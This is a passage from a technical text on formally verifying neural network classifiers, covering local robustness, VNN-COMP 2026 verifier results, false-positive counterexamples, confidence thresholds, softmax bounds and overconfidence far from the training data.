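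The ACAS Xu properties came from experts who knew what advice a pilot should get in a given situation, but nobody can write a comparable formula for which arrays of pixels show a stop sign. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues argued that it is very hard, if not impossible, to specify a task that imitates human perception. Adversarial examples suggested a requirement that avoids this problem. A barely visible change to an image shouldn't alter the network's answer, whatever the image shows. Every image in a test set then supplies a property to verify, without an expert. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues described local robustness and its counterpart for fairness as the dominant perspective in verifying and attacking neural networks.

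An attack can show that a network is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 problems, some with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that searches with PGD, found no counterexamples, while the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

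### One query for each rival class

A network $f$ is locally robust at a reference input $x_0$, with radius $\varepsilon$, if

$$\text{for all } x: \; \|x - x_0\| \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(x_0))$$

The distance $\|x - x_0\|$ is usually the largest change in any single coordinate, written $L_\infty$. The inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$ then form a box, which is convenient for computing bounds. For an image with brightness values from 0 to 255, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a radius of 1/255 lets every value move up or down by one level. Other common choices are the Euclidean distance ($L_2$) and the sum of the absolute changes ($L_1$).

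Let $c$ be the class of the reference input. An input keeps the class $c$ exactly when logit $c$ is larger than every other logit, so the verifier can ignore the softmax layer. For each rival class $j$, it has to answer one query:

$$\text{find } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\| \leq \varepsilon \text{ and } z_j(x) \geq z_c(x)$$

With $n$ classes there are $n - 1$ queries, so a classifier of handwritten digits needs nine. The network is robust at $x_0$ if none of them has a solution. The competition's file format joins the queries with "or" into a single specification. A tie between the two logits counts as a violation.

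Verifiers can add the *margin* $z_c - z_j$ to the network as an extra output and bound it directly. This is more precise than bounding the two logits separately. Suppose $z_c = 1 + e$ and $z_j = 0.5 + e$, where $e$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$. The first logit lies in $[0, 2]$ and the second in $[-0.5, 1.5]$. These ranges overlap, so they don't rule out a violation, but the margin is always 0.5.

Seshia and colleagues describe a version of the problem without a fixed radius, where the goal is to find the smallest change to the input that leads to a wrong answer. The network is robust for every radius below that distance and for none above it. Verifiers mostly use a fixed radius because answering a yes-or-no question is easier than finding an exact minimum.

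### The example network at (0.9, 0.5)

At the input $(0.9, 0.5)$ the example network has logits 1.8 and 1, so it predicts class A. There is only one rival and therefore one query: can logit A fall to 1 within the radius? Since $z_A = \max(2x_1,\; x_1 + x_2)$, lowering either input never raises logit A. Its minimum over the box is at the corner where both inputs are smallest:

$$z_A(0.9 - \varepsilon,\; 0.5 - \varepsilon) = \max(1.8 - 2\varepsilon,\; 1.4 - 2\varepsilon) = 1.8 - 2\varepsilon$$

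This is larger than 1 exactly when $\varepsilon < 0.4$, so the class stays A for every radius below 0.4. At radius 0.4, the corner is $(0.5, 0.1)$, where both logits equal 1. The class changes slightly beyond that radius, since the input $(0.49, 0.5)$ is 0.41 away from the reference input and has a logit A of 0.99, which makes it class B.

Bounding the two hidden neurons separately is again too loose. The first neuron's output is at least $1.4 - 2\varepsilon$, and the second's is at least $0.4 - 2\varepsilon$ or 0, whichever is larger. The sum of these bounds exceeds 1 only if $\varepsilon < 0.2$, whereas a case split on the second neuron proves robustness for every radius below 0.4.

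At this input, the critical radius is 0.4 for all three distances, because lowering $x_1$ to 0.5 and leaving $x_2$ alone produces a tie. At $(0.9, 0.9)$, the network has the same logits and confidence, but both inputs have to change to reach the nearest tie, at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The critical radius there is 0.4 for the largest change, about 0.57 for the Euclidean distance and 0.8 for the sum of the changes. A radius therefore means little unless we know which distance it refers to.

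### Why one run is enough

The definition of local robustness contains $f$ twice, which makes it look like a comparison between two runs. But the reference input $x_0$ is fixed. We can run the network on it once, note the class $c$, and treat $c$ as a constant from then on. The set of allowed runs is then

$$P = \{\text{runs whose input is more than } \varepsilon \text{ from } x_0\} \cup \{\text{runs that end in class } c\}$$

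Anyone who knows $c$ can check a run against this set without looking at any other run, as Boetius and Leue also point out.

This only works once someone has fixed the class. If we write the requirement before we have a network, as "all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$ get the same class, whichever it is", it fails the union test. The three small networks that showed that non-interference is not a single-run property also show this, with a reference input where $s = 0$ and a radius of 1. The first two networks each give one class to every input, so both are robust. The third, made up of their runs, changes its answer with $s$, so it is not robust.

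That example depends on $s$ being either 0 or 1. If the inputs vary continuously, so do the logits of a ReLU network, and the network cannot jump from one constant answer to the other. The conclusion still holds, by a different argument. For any run of any network, we can build a second network of the same shape, with all weights set to 0 and each bias set to the value that the neuron received in that run. The second network has the same run on that input and gives the same class everywhere, so it is robust. To admit every robust network, a set of allowed runs would therefore have to contain every run, and it would then admit every network.

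If the class is left open, refuting robustness takes two runs, one on $x_0$ and one on an input that gets a different class, so robustness is a 2-safety property. For someone verifying a finished network, the difference is one extra run. The difference matters more after retraining, because if the class at $x_0$ has changed from A to B, "locally robust at $x_0$" now refers to a different set of allowed runs.

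### True labels and predicted classes

Definitions differ on where the class $c$ comes from. In Seshia and colleagues' definition, the forbidden outputs can be all labels other than the correct one. Athavale and colleagues use the class that the network predicts for $x_0$, and *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does the same.

The two versions agree whenever the network classifies the reference input $x_0$ correctly. If it doesn't, the true-label version fails for every radius, because $x_0$ is itself a counterexample. The predicted-class version may still hold, in which case the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the box. The true label also has the advantage of coming from the data set rather than the network, so the property is a single-run property from the start and stays the same when researchers compare several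 networks.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Ladner and colleagues report it for two networks trained to be robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images, with a radius of 2/255. The smaller network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. The wider network classified 85.4% correctly, but its certified accuracy was lower, at 60.3%.

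This doesn't establish that the smaller network is more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for the smaller network and 14.3% for the wider one. If the networks were robust on all of those images, their shares would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network would rank higher. Across the six networks in this experiment, the verifier timed out 2,994 times, after about 35 days of computing in total.

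Seshia and colleagues also classify properties by whether one run is enough to judge them. One run is enough for trace properties, which include robustness around a fixed input, most requirements relating a network's output to its input, and some testing criteria, such as whether an input activates a particular neuron. Their hyperproperties include robustness for all inputs, monotonicity (for example, that a higher income never hurts a loan application), and invariance under changes such as moving an object within a picture. They classify these three as 2-safety. Fairness and average-case robustness are probabilistic hyperproperties.

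Their classification of robustness for all inputs depends on which label the definition uses. The first of their two formulas requires similar outputs for any two inputs that are close together, so a violation takes two runs. The second forbids, for every input $x$, a set of wrong labels on all inputs near $x$. If that set depends only on the correct label of $x$, one run can violate the formula, which makes it a single-run property. This version is hard to use in practice because it needs a correct label for every possible input.

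### What verifiers could decide in 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, compared with the eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues reported for 2025. The regular benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

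Seven of the benchmarks ask whether an image classifier keeps its answer when pixels change slightly. α,β-CROWN's results on them were as follows.

| Benchmark | Networks | Time limit | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 residual networks, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 residual network, 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
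| Vision transformers | 2 small transformers, about 70,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA | 9 fully connected networks, 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Certified training | 6 convolutional networks trained for robustness | 6 min | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 3 networks with mostly binary weights, 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 1 convolutional network, 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

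(The parameters are the weights and biases. Where the limits are in minutes, the figures for certified training and VGG-16 are averages.)

Altogether, α,β-CROWN decided 704 of these 903 instances, or 78%. On the other 17 benchmarks, it decided all but 10 of 2,470. So 199 of the 209 instances it did not decide concern the robustness of image classifiers.

The benchmarks' designers left out easy cases, so these shares do not measure how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that a simple bound calculation could already prove robust. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which PGD found a counterexample. The designer of the certified-training benchmark first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, then chose three of every ten instances from those on which it timed out.

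VGG-16, the largest network in the table, is the only one on which α,β-CROWN decided every property. It has 138 million parameters and takes images with 150,528 values, but some properties in its benchmark let only one pixel change, which leaves few ReLUs unstable. Others let every pixel change. The vision transformers were much harder to verify, although they have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Their attention layers, which let each part of an image influence how the network processes the others, involve operations that, unlike a ReLU, are not made up of straight pieces.

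On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 instances, while the next best tool proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample to any of ACT's answers, so it received full points. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Without proofs that an independent program can check, ACT's 77 additional answers remain unconfirmed.

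Rounding causes problems when two classes have nearly equal scores. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell outside the limits by a small tolerance. In the example network, robustness at $(0.9, 0.5)$ holds for a radius of 0.39999, but a tool allowed to exceed the limits by 0.0001 could return an input in class B. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claims a proof.

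### What a proof leaves open

Each proof of local robustness applies to one box of inputs. Boetius and Leue object that these boxes cover the input space only sparsely, and that a network in use will very likely receive inputs outside all of them. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 1/255, the box spans at most 2/255 of the range in each of 3,072 dimensions, so it fills less than $10^{-6400}$ of the input space. This fraction exaggerates the problem, because almost all of the input space is meaningless noise. But a new photograph will hardly ever match a test image to within one brightness level at every pixel, so a proof for the test image will hardly ever apply to the photograph.

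A partial reply is to treat the proofs as a statistical sample. Seshia and colleagues mention adversarial frequency, a measure by Bastani and colleagues of how often a network fails to be locally robust. If the test images are a random sample of what the network will encounter, certified accuracy gives a cautious estimate of the chance that the next image will be both correctly classified and robust. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about one percentage point. The estimate does not guarantee anything about a particular new image, and it can be wrong if the network is used on different kinds of images. Properties that cover all pairs of nearby inputs do not depend on a sample, but they are not single-run properties.

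Pixel boxes also leave out many harmless changes. Moving a camera slightly can alter many pixels by a large amount while the scene stays the same. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose *semantic robustness*, which measures changes in the scene (where the cars and pedestrians are, for example) rather than in the pixels. They also point out that some misclassifications matter more than others. In an automatic braking system, a wrong label matters only if it affects whether the car keeps its distance from obstacles.

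Verifiers can handle some such changes. In one 2026 benchmark, the box for each image covers the pixel values that arise as a camera moves or turns in an indoor scene, and α,β-CROWN decided 99 of 100 instances. The movements are tiny, however, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. In another benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a digit and feeds them to a digit classifier, and verifiers must determine whether the classifier recognises all of them. Six tools decided all 72 instances.

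A second objection is that no classifier that gives more than one class on a continuous range of inputs can be robust at every input. Such a classifier has a *decision boundary*, where the predicted class changes, and inputs closer to it than the chosen radius aren't robust. Retraining can move the boundary but can't remove it. The example network gives the input $(0.51, 0.3)$ a logit A of 1.02, so it is robust there only for radii below 0.01. The share of robust inputs falls as the radius grows. For the smallest digit classifier in Afzal and colleagues' study, α,β-CROWN proved 294 of 993 images robust at a radius of 0.03 and 96 at 0.05.

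Failing local robustness near a boundary isn't necessarily a defect, since some inputs are ambiguous. The example network's confidence at $(0.51, 0.3)$ is only 0.505. Athavale and colleagues propose requiring robustness only where the confidence exceeds a threshold, which exempts inputs like this one. Two classes tie exactly on a boundary, so the confidence there can't be more than 0.5. But confidence may rise steeply within a short distance of the boundary, so a network can be highly confident about an input that a small change would push into another class.

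### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

In one of Afzal and colleagues' examples, α,β-CROWN altered an image of a handwritten 0 until the network classified it as a 6. The altered image is a counterexample to robustness by the usual definition, but it also looks like a 6. Afzal and colleagues call a counterexample a *false positive* if a domain expert would accept the network's label for it. The expert may accept several labels for one image, such as both 4 and 9 for an untidy digit.

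They measured how often this happens by running α,β-CROWN on six networks from earlier competitions, using about 1,000 randomly chosen images from each data set. Three networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, with radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and three classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with a radius of 0.03. They used a panel of other neural networks in place of the expert because there were too many counterexamples for people to inspect. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine networks on the digit panel, or at least four of the 13 on the photograph panel, chose it.

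The panel classed 190 of the 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of the 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4%) as false positives. The paper's headline figures, 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, each match only one network and radius. Afzal and colleagues inspected the counterexamples for those two cases by hand. For the digits, they disagreed with the panel on 13 of its 48 false positives and found 44 more among the 647 counterexamples it had classed as real errors. That makes 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%. The paper gives 12.86%, which is inconsistent with both these counts and its own figure of 88.63% for real errors. For the photographs, the corrected share was 5.7%.

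The panel of neural networks is a poor substitute for a person, since it recognised only 35 of the 79 digit counterexamples that people considered acceptable. The networks may not disagree on images that look ambiguous to people, and they may also share the same errors.

Afzal and colleagues' remedy is to change the property. Let $E(x_0)$ be the set of labels that the panel accepts for the reference image. The network may now give any of these labels to the inputs in the box, and a counterexample needs some other class $i$ that does at least as well as all of them:

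$$\text{find } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\| \leq \varepsilon \text{ and } z_i(x) \geq z_j(x) \text{ for every } j \in E(x_0)$$

For an image that could be a 4 or a 9, the verifier has to find a change that makes the network give some other answer, such as 8. This is still a single-run property, because the panel's labels are fixed before the search begins. On the digit network previously checked by hand, the new search returned 682 counterexamples, and people judged 22 of them (3.2%) to be false positives.

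Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual definition can be so strict that it makes trustworthy networks look untrustworthy. Their results support this only weakly. Under the new property, the number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307 out of 993, and the verifier still found what people considered a real error for 660 images. In most cases where the first counterexample was a false positive, the network also made a real mistake elsewhere in the same box. The false positives therefore rarely change the verdict on whether the network is robust, and are mainly a problem for anyone who wants to learn from a counterexample or use it for retraining.

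## A minimum confidence for every input

Local robustness restricts which class a network may give to inputs near a reference point. A confidence threshold restricts how decisive the network's answer must be, whatever the class:

$$\text{for all } x \in X: \; \text{conf}(f(x)) \geq \kappa$$

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues used this formula only as an illustration, with $X$ as the whole input space, and didn't try to verify it. Requiring it for every input would be strange, because a network that tells classes apart usually can't meet a threshold above one half.

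### What the threshold demands

The softmax values of $n$ classes sum to 1, so the largest is at least $1/n$. Every network with $n$ classes therefore meets a confidence threshold of $1/n$ or less on every input. With ten classes, for example, the confidence is always at least 0.1.

A threshold above ½ demands a great deal. Suppose that $X$ is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and that the network is continuous, as every ReLU network is. Then the network can meet the threshold only by giving every input in $X$ the same class. To prove this, write $p_i(x)$ for the softmax value of class $i$, and let

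$$C_i = \{x \in X : p_i(x) \geq \kappa\}$$

Each $C_i$ is closed, because $p_i$ is continuous. No two of them overlap, because two softmax values above ½ would sum to more than 1. If the threshold holds, the $C_i$ also cover $X$. But a connected set can't be divided into finitely many disjoint non-empty closed sets unless there is only one. So one of the $C_i$ is all of $X$.

This is because, on a path from an input in class A to an input in class B, the softmax value of A starts above ½ and ends below it, so at some point it is exactly ½. The other classes share the remaining half, so the confidence at that point is ½, which is below the threshold. With three or more classes, the argument also excludes $\kappa = ½$, because softmax values are never zero and so two of them can't both reach ½.

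The proof doesn't cover digital images, because their pixels take only 256 brightness values and a network could jump from one class to another between one value and the next. With two classes and $\kappa = 0.6$, however, the gap between the logits would have to go from 0.41 to −0.41 in that single step. Verifiers usually let pixel values vary continuously, and the proof applies in that case.

Thresholds between $1/n$ and ½ allow several classes, but they limit how the classes can meet. Where $m$ classes tie for first place, the confidence is at most $1/m$. With three classes and $\kappa = 0.4$, two classes may share a boundary, but all three can't meet at a point. On the boundary between A and B, class C also has to trail far enough behind. If A and B both have logit $t$ and C has logit 0, the confidence is

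$$\frac{e^t}{2e^t + 1}$$

and this reaches 0.4 only when $t$ is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For $\kappa = 0.45$ the required lead is 1.50, and it grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches ½.

The example network has two classes, so it has no middle range. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ both logits equal 1 and the confidence is 0.5, so the network fails the threshold $\kappa = 0.6$ on the square $[0,1] \times [0,1]$. If $X$ contains only the inputs with $x_1 \geq 0.9$, logit A is at least 1.8, the gap is at least 0.8, and the confidence is at least 0.69, so the network satisfies even the threshold $\kappa = 0.65$. If we also add the small square in which both inputs are at most 0.19, logit A is at most 0.38 there, so the network chooses class B with a confidence of at least 0.65. $X$ then contains inputs from both classes, and the network still satisfies the threshold. This doesn't contradict the proof,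 because $X$ now consists of two separate pieces.

Whether a threshold is trivial, impossible or informative therefore depends mostly on $X$. To state a useful threshold, someone has to describe a set that contains only inputs with a clear right answer. Experts could do this for ACAS Xu, but for photographs the usual substitute is a small box around each photograph, as in local robustness.

### From confidence to a margin between logits

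A counterexample to the threshold is a single input on which all $n$ softmax values are below $\kappa$. Verifiers built for ReLU networks can't search for one directly because softmax contains exponentials, but they can work with differences between logits.

Let $c$ be the class with the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_c}$ gives

$$\text{conf}(f(x)) = \frac{1}{1 + S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-(z_c - z_j)}$$

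so the confidence is at least $\kappa$ exactly when $S \leq (1-\kappa)/\kappa$. Let $m$ be the margin between $z_c$ and the largest rival logit. The sum $S$ has $n-1$ terms, of which the largest is $e^{-m}$, and therefore

$$e^{-m} \;\leq\; S \;\leq\; (n-1)\,e^{-m}$$

If the right-hand side is at most $(1-\kappa)/\kappa$, so is $S$. Taking logarithms gives a margin that guarantees the threshold:

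$$m \;\geq\; \ln\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa} + \ln(n-1)$$

The left-hand side gives a margin that is necessary but may not be enough:

$$m \;\geq\; \ln\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

For three classes and $\kappa = 0.8$, a margin of 2.08 guarantees the required confidence, and a margin of at least 1.39 is necessary. Between these values, whether the confidence reaches 0.8 depends on the lowest logit. For example, the logits $(2,\; 0.3,\; 0.3)$ and $(2,\; 0.3,\; -5)$ both have a margin of 1.7, but the first give a confidence of 0.73 and the second 0.84. With two classes, the two margins are equal because $\ln(n-1)$ is zero. With 1,000 classes and the same threshold, the guarantee requires a margin of 8.29, while the necessary minimum is still 1.39.

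For a connected $X$ and a threshold above ½, the check looks much like local robustness. The verifier runs the network on any input in $X$ and notes the class $c$. If the threshold holds, every other input in $X$ must also get class $c$, so there is one query for each rival:

$$\text{find } x \in X \text{ with } z_c(x) - z_j(x) < T$$

The threshold holds if no query has a solution when $T$ is the guaranteeing margin, and it fails if some query has a solution when $T$ is the necessary margin. The solution itself isn't a counterexample if the network assigns it to another class with high confidence, but then every path in $X$ from it to an input in class $c$ contains one.

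A verifier can often settle cases between the two margins by bounding each rival separately. If $z_c$ exceeds each rival $z_j$ by at least $m_j$ throughout $X$, the confidence is at least $1/(1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j})$. For example, margins of 1.7 and 4 over two rivals guarantee a confidence of at least 0.83, which proves the threshold of 0.8 even though 1.7 is below 2.08.

Tight bounds on the logits matter as much as the treatment of softmax. On the example network with $x_1 \geq 0.9$, bounding the two hidden neurons separately gives only $z_A \geq 0.9$, which doesn't even prove that the class is A. But $\text{ReLU}(t)$ is never less than $t$, so $z_A$ is at least $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$, which is at least 1.8. This bound proves the threshold of 0.65 without a case split.

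### Bounds on softmax

Margins are enough to verify a plain confidence threshold, but some properties use confidence within a longer formula, for instance as a premise in a comparison of two runs. To check these properties, the verifier needs an approximation of softmax that it can analyze.

Athavale and colleagues built theirs in 2024 for Marabou, a verifier that uses a variant of the simplex method and accepts only functions made of straight pieces. They start by writing softmax with the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$:

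$$p_i = \sigma\Big(z_i - \ln \sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}\Big)$$

The logarithm of the sum is at least the largest rival logit, and exceeds it by at most $\ln(n-1)$. If $m$ is now the margin of class $i$ over its best rival (negative if the rival is ahead), then

$$\sigma(m - \ln(n-1)) \;\leq\; p_i \;\leq\; \sigma(m)$$

The paper prints the lower bound with a plus sign in front of $\ln(n-1)$, which can't be right. When three logits are equal, each softmax value is ⅓, but the printed bound gives ⅔. A minus sign gives exactly ⅓ and is consistent with the error formula in the paper's appendix, so the plus appears to be a typo.

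With $a = e^{-m}$, the gap between the two bounds is

$$\frac{1}{1+a} - \frac{1}{1+(n-1)a} = \frac{(n-2)\,a}{(1+a)(1+(n-1)a)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 1/\sqrt{n-1}$, where the gap is largest:

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2} = \frac{\sqrt{n-1}-1}{\sqrt{n-1}+1}$$

| Classes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

With ten classes, the lower and upper bounds on confidence can be 0.5 apart, so Athavale and colleagues limit their method to networks with two to five outputs. But the gap is widest at low confidence. For three classes, the widest gap is between 0.41 and 0.59, while at a margin of 2.08 the bounds are 0.80 and 0.89.

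The logistic function is itself a curve, so they replace it with 35 straight segments that stay within 0.005 of it. They build the segments from maximum and minimum operations because Marabou cannot express "if". The approximation can add 0.01 to the gap. The paper states that there is no error for networks with two outputs, but by its own formula this 0.01 remains.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bounds softmax with curves instead of straight pieces, and the curves depend on the range that each logit can have. The lower bound curves upwards (it is convex) and the upper bound curves downwards (it is concave), so the region between them is convex and standard optimisation methods can search it without case splits. The best of these bounds use the logarithm of softmax. For two classes whose logits differ by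 at most 2, the paper's formulas give the following bounds at the point where the logits are equal and the true value is 0.5.

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant over the whole range | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Linear, from earlier work on transformers | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Convex, from the sum of exponentials | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Convex, from the logarithm of the sum | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The earlier linear upper bound is worse here than a constant. Wei and colleagues also found it worse in simulations, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. With more than two classes, neither convex lower bound is always better. For two classes, the 35 segments from 2024 are more accurate than any bound in the table, but they may require case splits. For many classes with narrow ranges, the convex bounds are more accurate than the segments, because the convex bounds approach the true value while the gap caused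 by $\ln(n-1)$ remains.

One of Wei and colleagues' experiments comes close to verifying a minimum confidence. They used ensembles of five digit classifiers that average their members' softmax values, so no single margin determines an ensemble's confidence. For 100 test images, they bounded how badly the ensemble could score on the true class when every pixel may change slightly. The score is the average negative logarithm of the true class's softmax value, which we can convert into a geometric mean softmax value. This mean is 0.90 on the unaltered images. It is guaranteed to be at least 0.78 when pixels may change by up to 2/256, and at least 0.50 when they may change by up to 4/256. These bounds are slightly better than the earlier linear bounds, which guarantee 0.77 and 0.48, but they increased the running time from 11 to 92 seconds per image with a general-purpose solver.

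The new bounds helped more in networks with attention layers. These layers apply softmax in the middle of the computation, so a loose bound there affects every later step. On a medium-sized digit classifier with attention layers, at a radius of 5/256, Wei and colleagues could prove 30.0% of test images robust with the older linear bounds and 71.6% with linear versions of their new bounds.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

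A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The maximum calibration error is the largest difference in any group.

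We can estimate the minimum size of this error from test results in Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on test images and an accuracy of 91.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 75.1% and 68.0%. The expected calibration error is therefore at least 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100. It may be larger, because overconfidence in one group of predictions can cancel underconfidence in another when we compare only the averages. The digit classifier was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 99.1% and an accuracy of 99.5%.

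Like test accuracy, calibration isn't a single-run property, because a calibrated network can make confident mistakes if it gives enough correct answers at the same confidence. Calibration also depends on the true labels and on how often each kind of input occurs, which a proof of minimum confidence doesn't take into account.

Scaling the logits can raise the minimum confidence without improving any answers. Multiplying all logits by 5 preserves their order, so every predicted class stays the same. On the example network with $x_1 \geq 0.9$, it increases the smallest gap from 0.8 to 4 and the minimum confidence from 0.69 to 0.98. In general, if the margin never falls below some positive number on $X$, a large enough factor can meet any threshold below 1. Dividing the logits by a constant, called the temperature, has the opposite effect, and practitioners use it to correct overconfidence.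 A proof that $\text{conf}(f(x)) \geq 0.98$ is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how well calibrated the network is on similar inputs.

### High confidence far from the data

Calibration figures describe inputs that resemble the test set. For inputs that are very different from the training data, Hein and colleagues prove that ReLU networks almost always become extremely confident. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, so from some point on, $\alpha x$ stays in one region. There the logits have the form

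$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the class with the largest slope $s_k$ eventually has the highest score, and its margin grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence tends to 1. This requires only that no two classes have the same linear part in a region, which rules out ties between slopes in almost every direction.

On the example network, the direction $(1, 0.5)$ gives $z_A = 2\alpha$ and $z_B = 1$. The confidence is 0.73 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.993 for $\alpha = 3$. But in a quarter of all directions, those in which $x_1$ is negative and larger in absolute value than $x_2$, both hidden neurons output 0, so the logits stay at 0 and 1 and the confidence stays at 0.73 however large $\alpha$ gets. The theorem's condition fails in this region because the two logits have the same linear part. Hein and colleagues consider such regions hardly imaginable in a normally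 trained network unless the network's output is constant.

This makes a confidence threshold easy to prove on inputs where it is useless. The example network satisfies $\kappa = 0.99$ for every input with $x_1 \geq 3$, although its inputs are supposed to lie between 0 and 1.

Images have limited brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1. After they cut the brightness values back to the permitted range, each of their four ordinarily trained networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images. Even without scaling, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on smoothed noise and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set), which don't belong to any of its classes.

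Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because a margin that grows without limit still does so after division by a constant. Hein and colleagues instead changed the training with a method called ACET, in which half of each batch consists of noise images. For each noise image, training searches nearby for the version on which the network is most confident and lowers its confidence there. On the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise altered in this way fell from 100% to 11.2%, and the test error didn't rise. Average confidence was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images. The theorem still holds after this training, but the input had to be multiplied by a larger factor, with a median of 45.3, to make the CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident.

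Removing the effect entirely requires changing the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the original classes as the input moves far from the data.

### Certified upper limits on confidence

For unfamiliar inputs, then, the useful requirement is a maximum confidence. Around an input $x_0$ that belongs to none of the classes, it reads

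$$\text{for all } x: \; \|x - x_0\| \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{conf}(f(x)) \leq u$$

This is again a single-run property, and bounds on logit differences are enough to prove it. If $d_{kl}$ is an upper bound on $z_k - z_l$ throughout the box, with $d_{kk} = 0$, the confidence is at most $\max_k 1/\sum_l e^{-d_{kl}}$. For the example network in the box of radius 0.1 around $(0.5, 0.5)$, bounding each neuron separately shows that logit A lies between 0.8 and 1.4, so the confidence is at most 0.60. The true maximum is 0.55.

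Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train networks to keep this limit low. During training, they compute the bounds on images from a collection of 50 million and penalise the network when the bounds are high. In one example, they give a CIFAR-10 classifier a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not one of its ten classes, and prove that the classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% for every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

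The AUC measures how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images. It is the probability that a random familiar image receives a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. The guaranteed AUC replaces the confidence on each unfamiliar image with its certified upper limit, so it holds even if an attacker alters that image.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Radius | Accuracy | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
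|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Digits | Pictures of clothing | 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.01 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |

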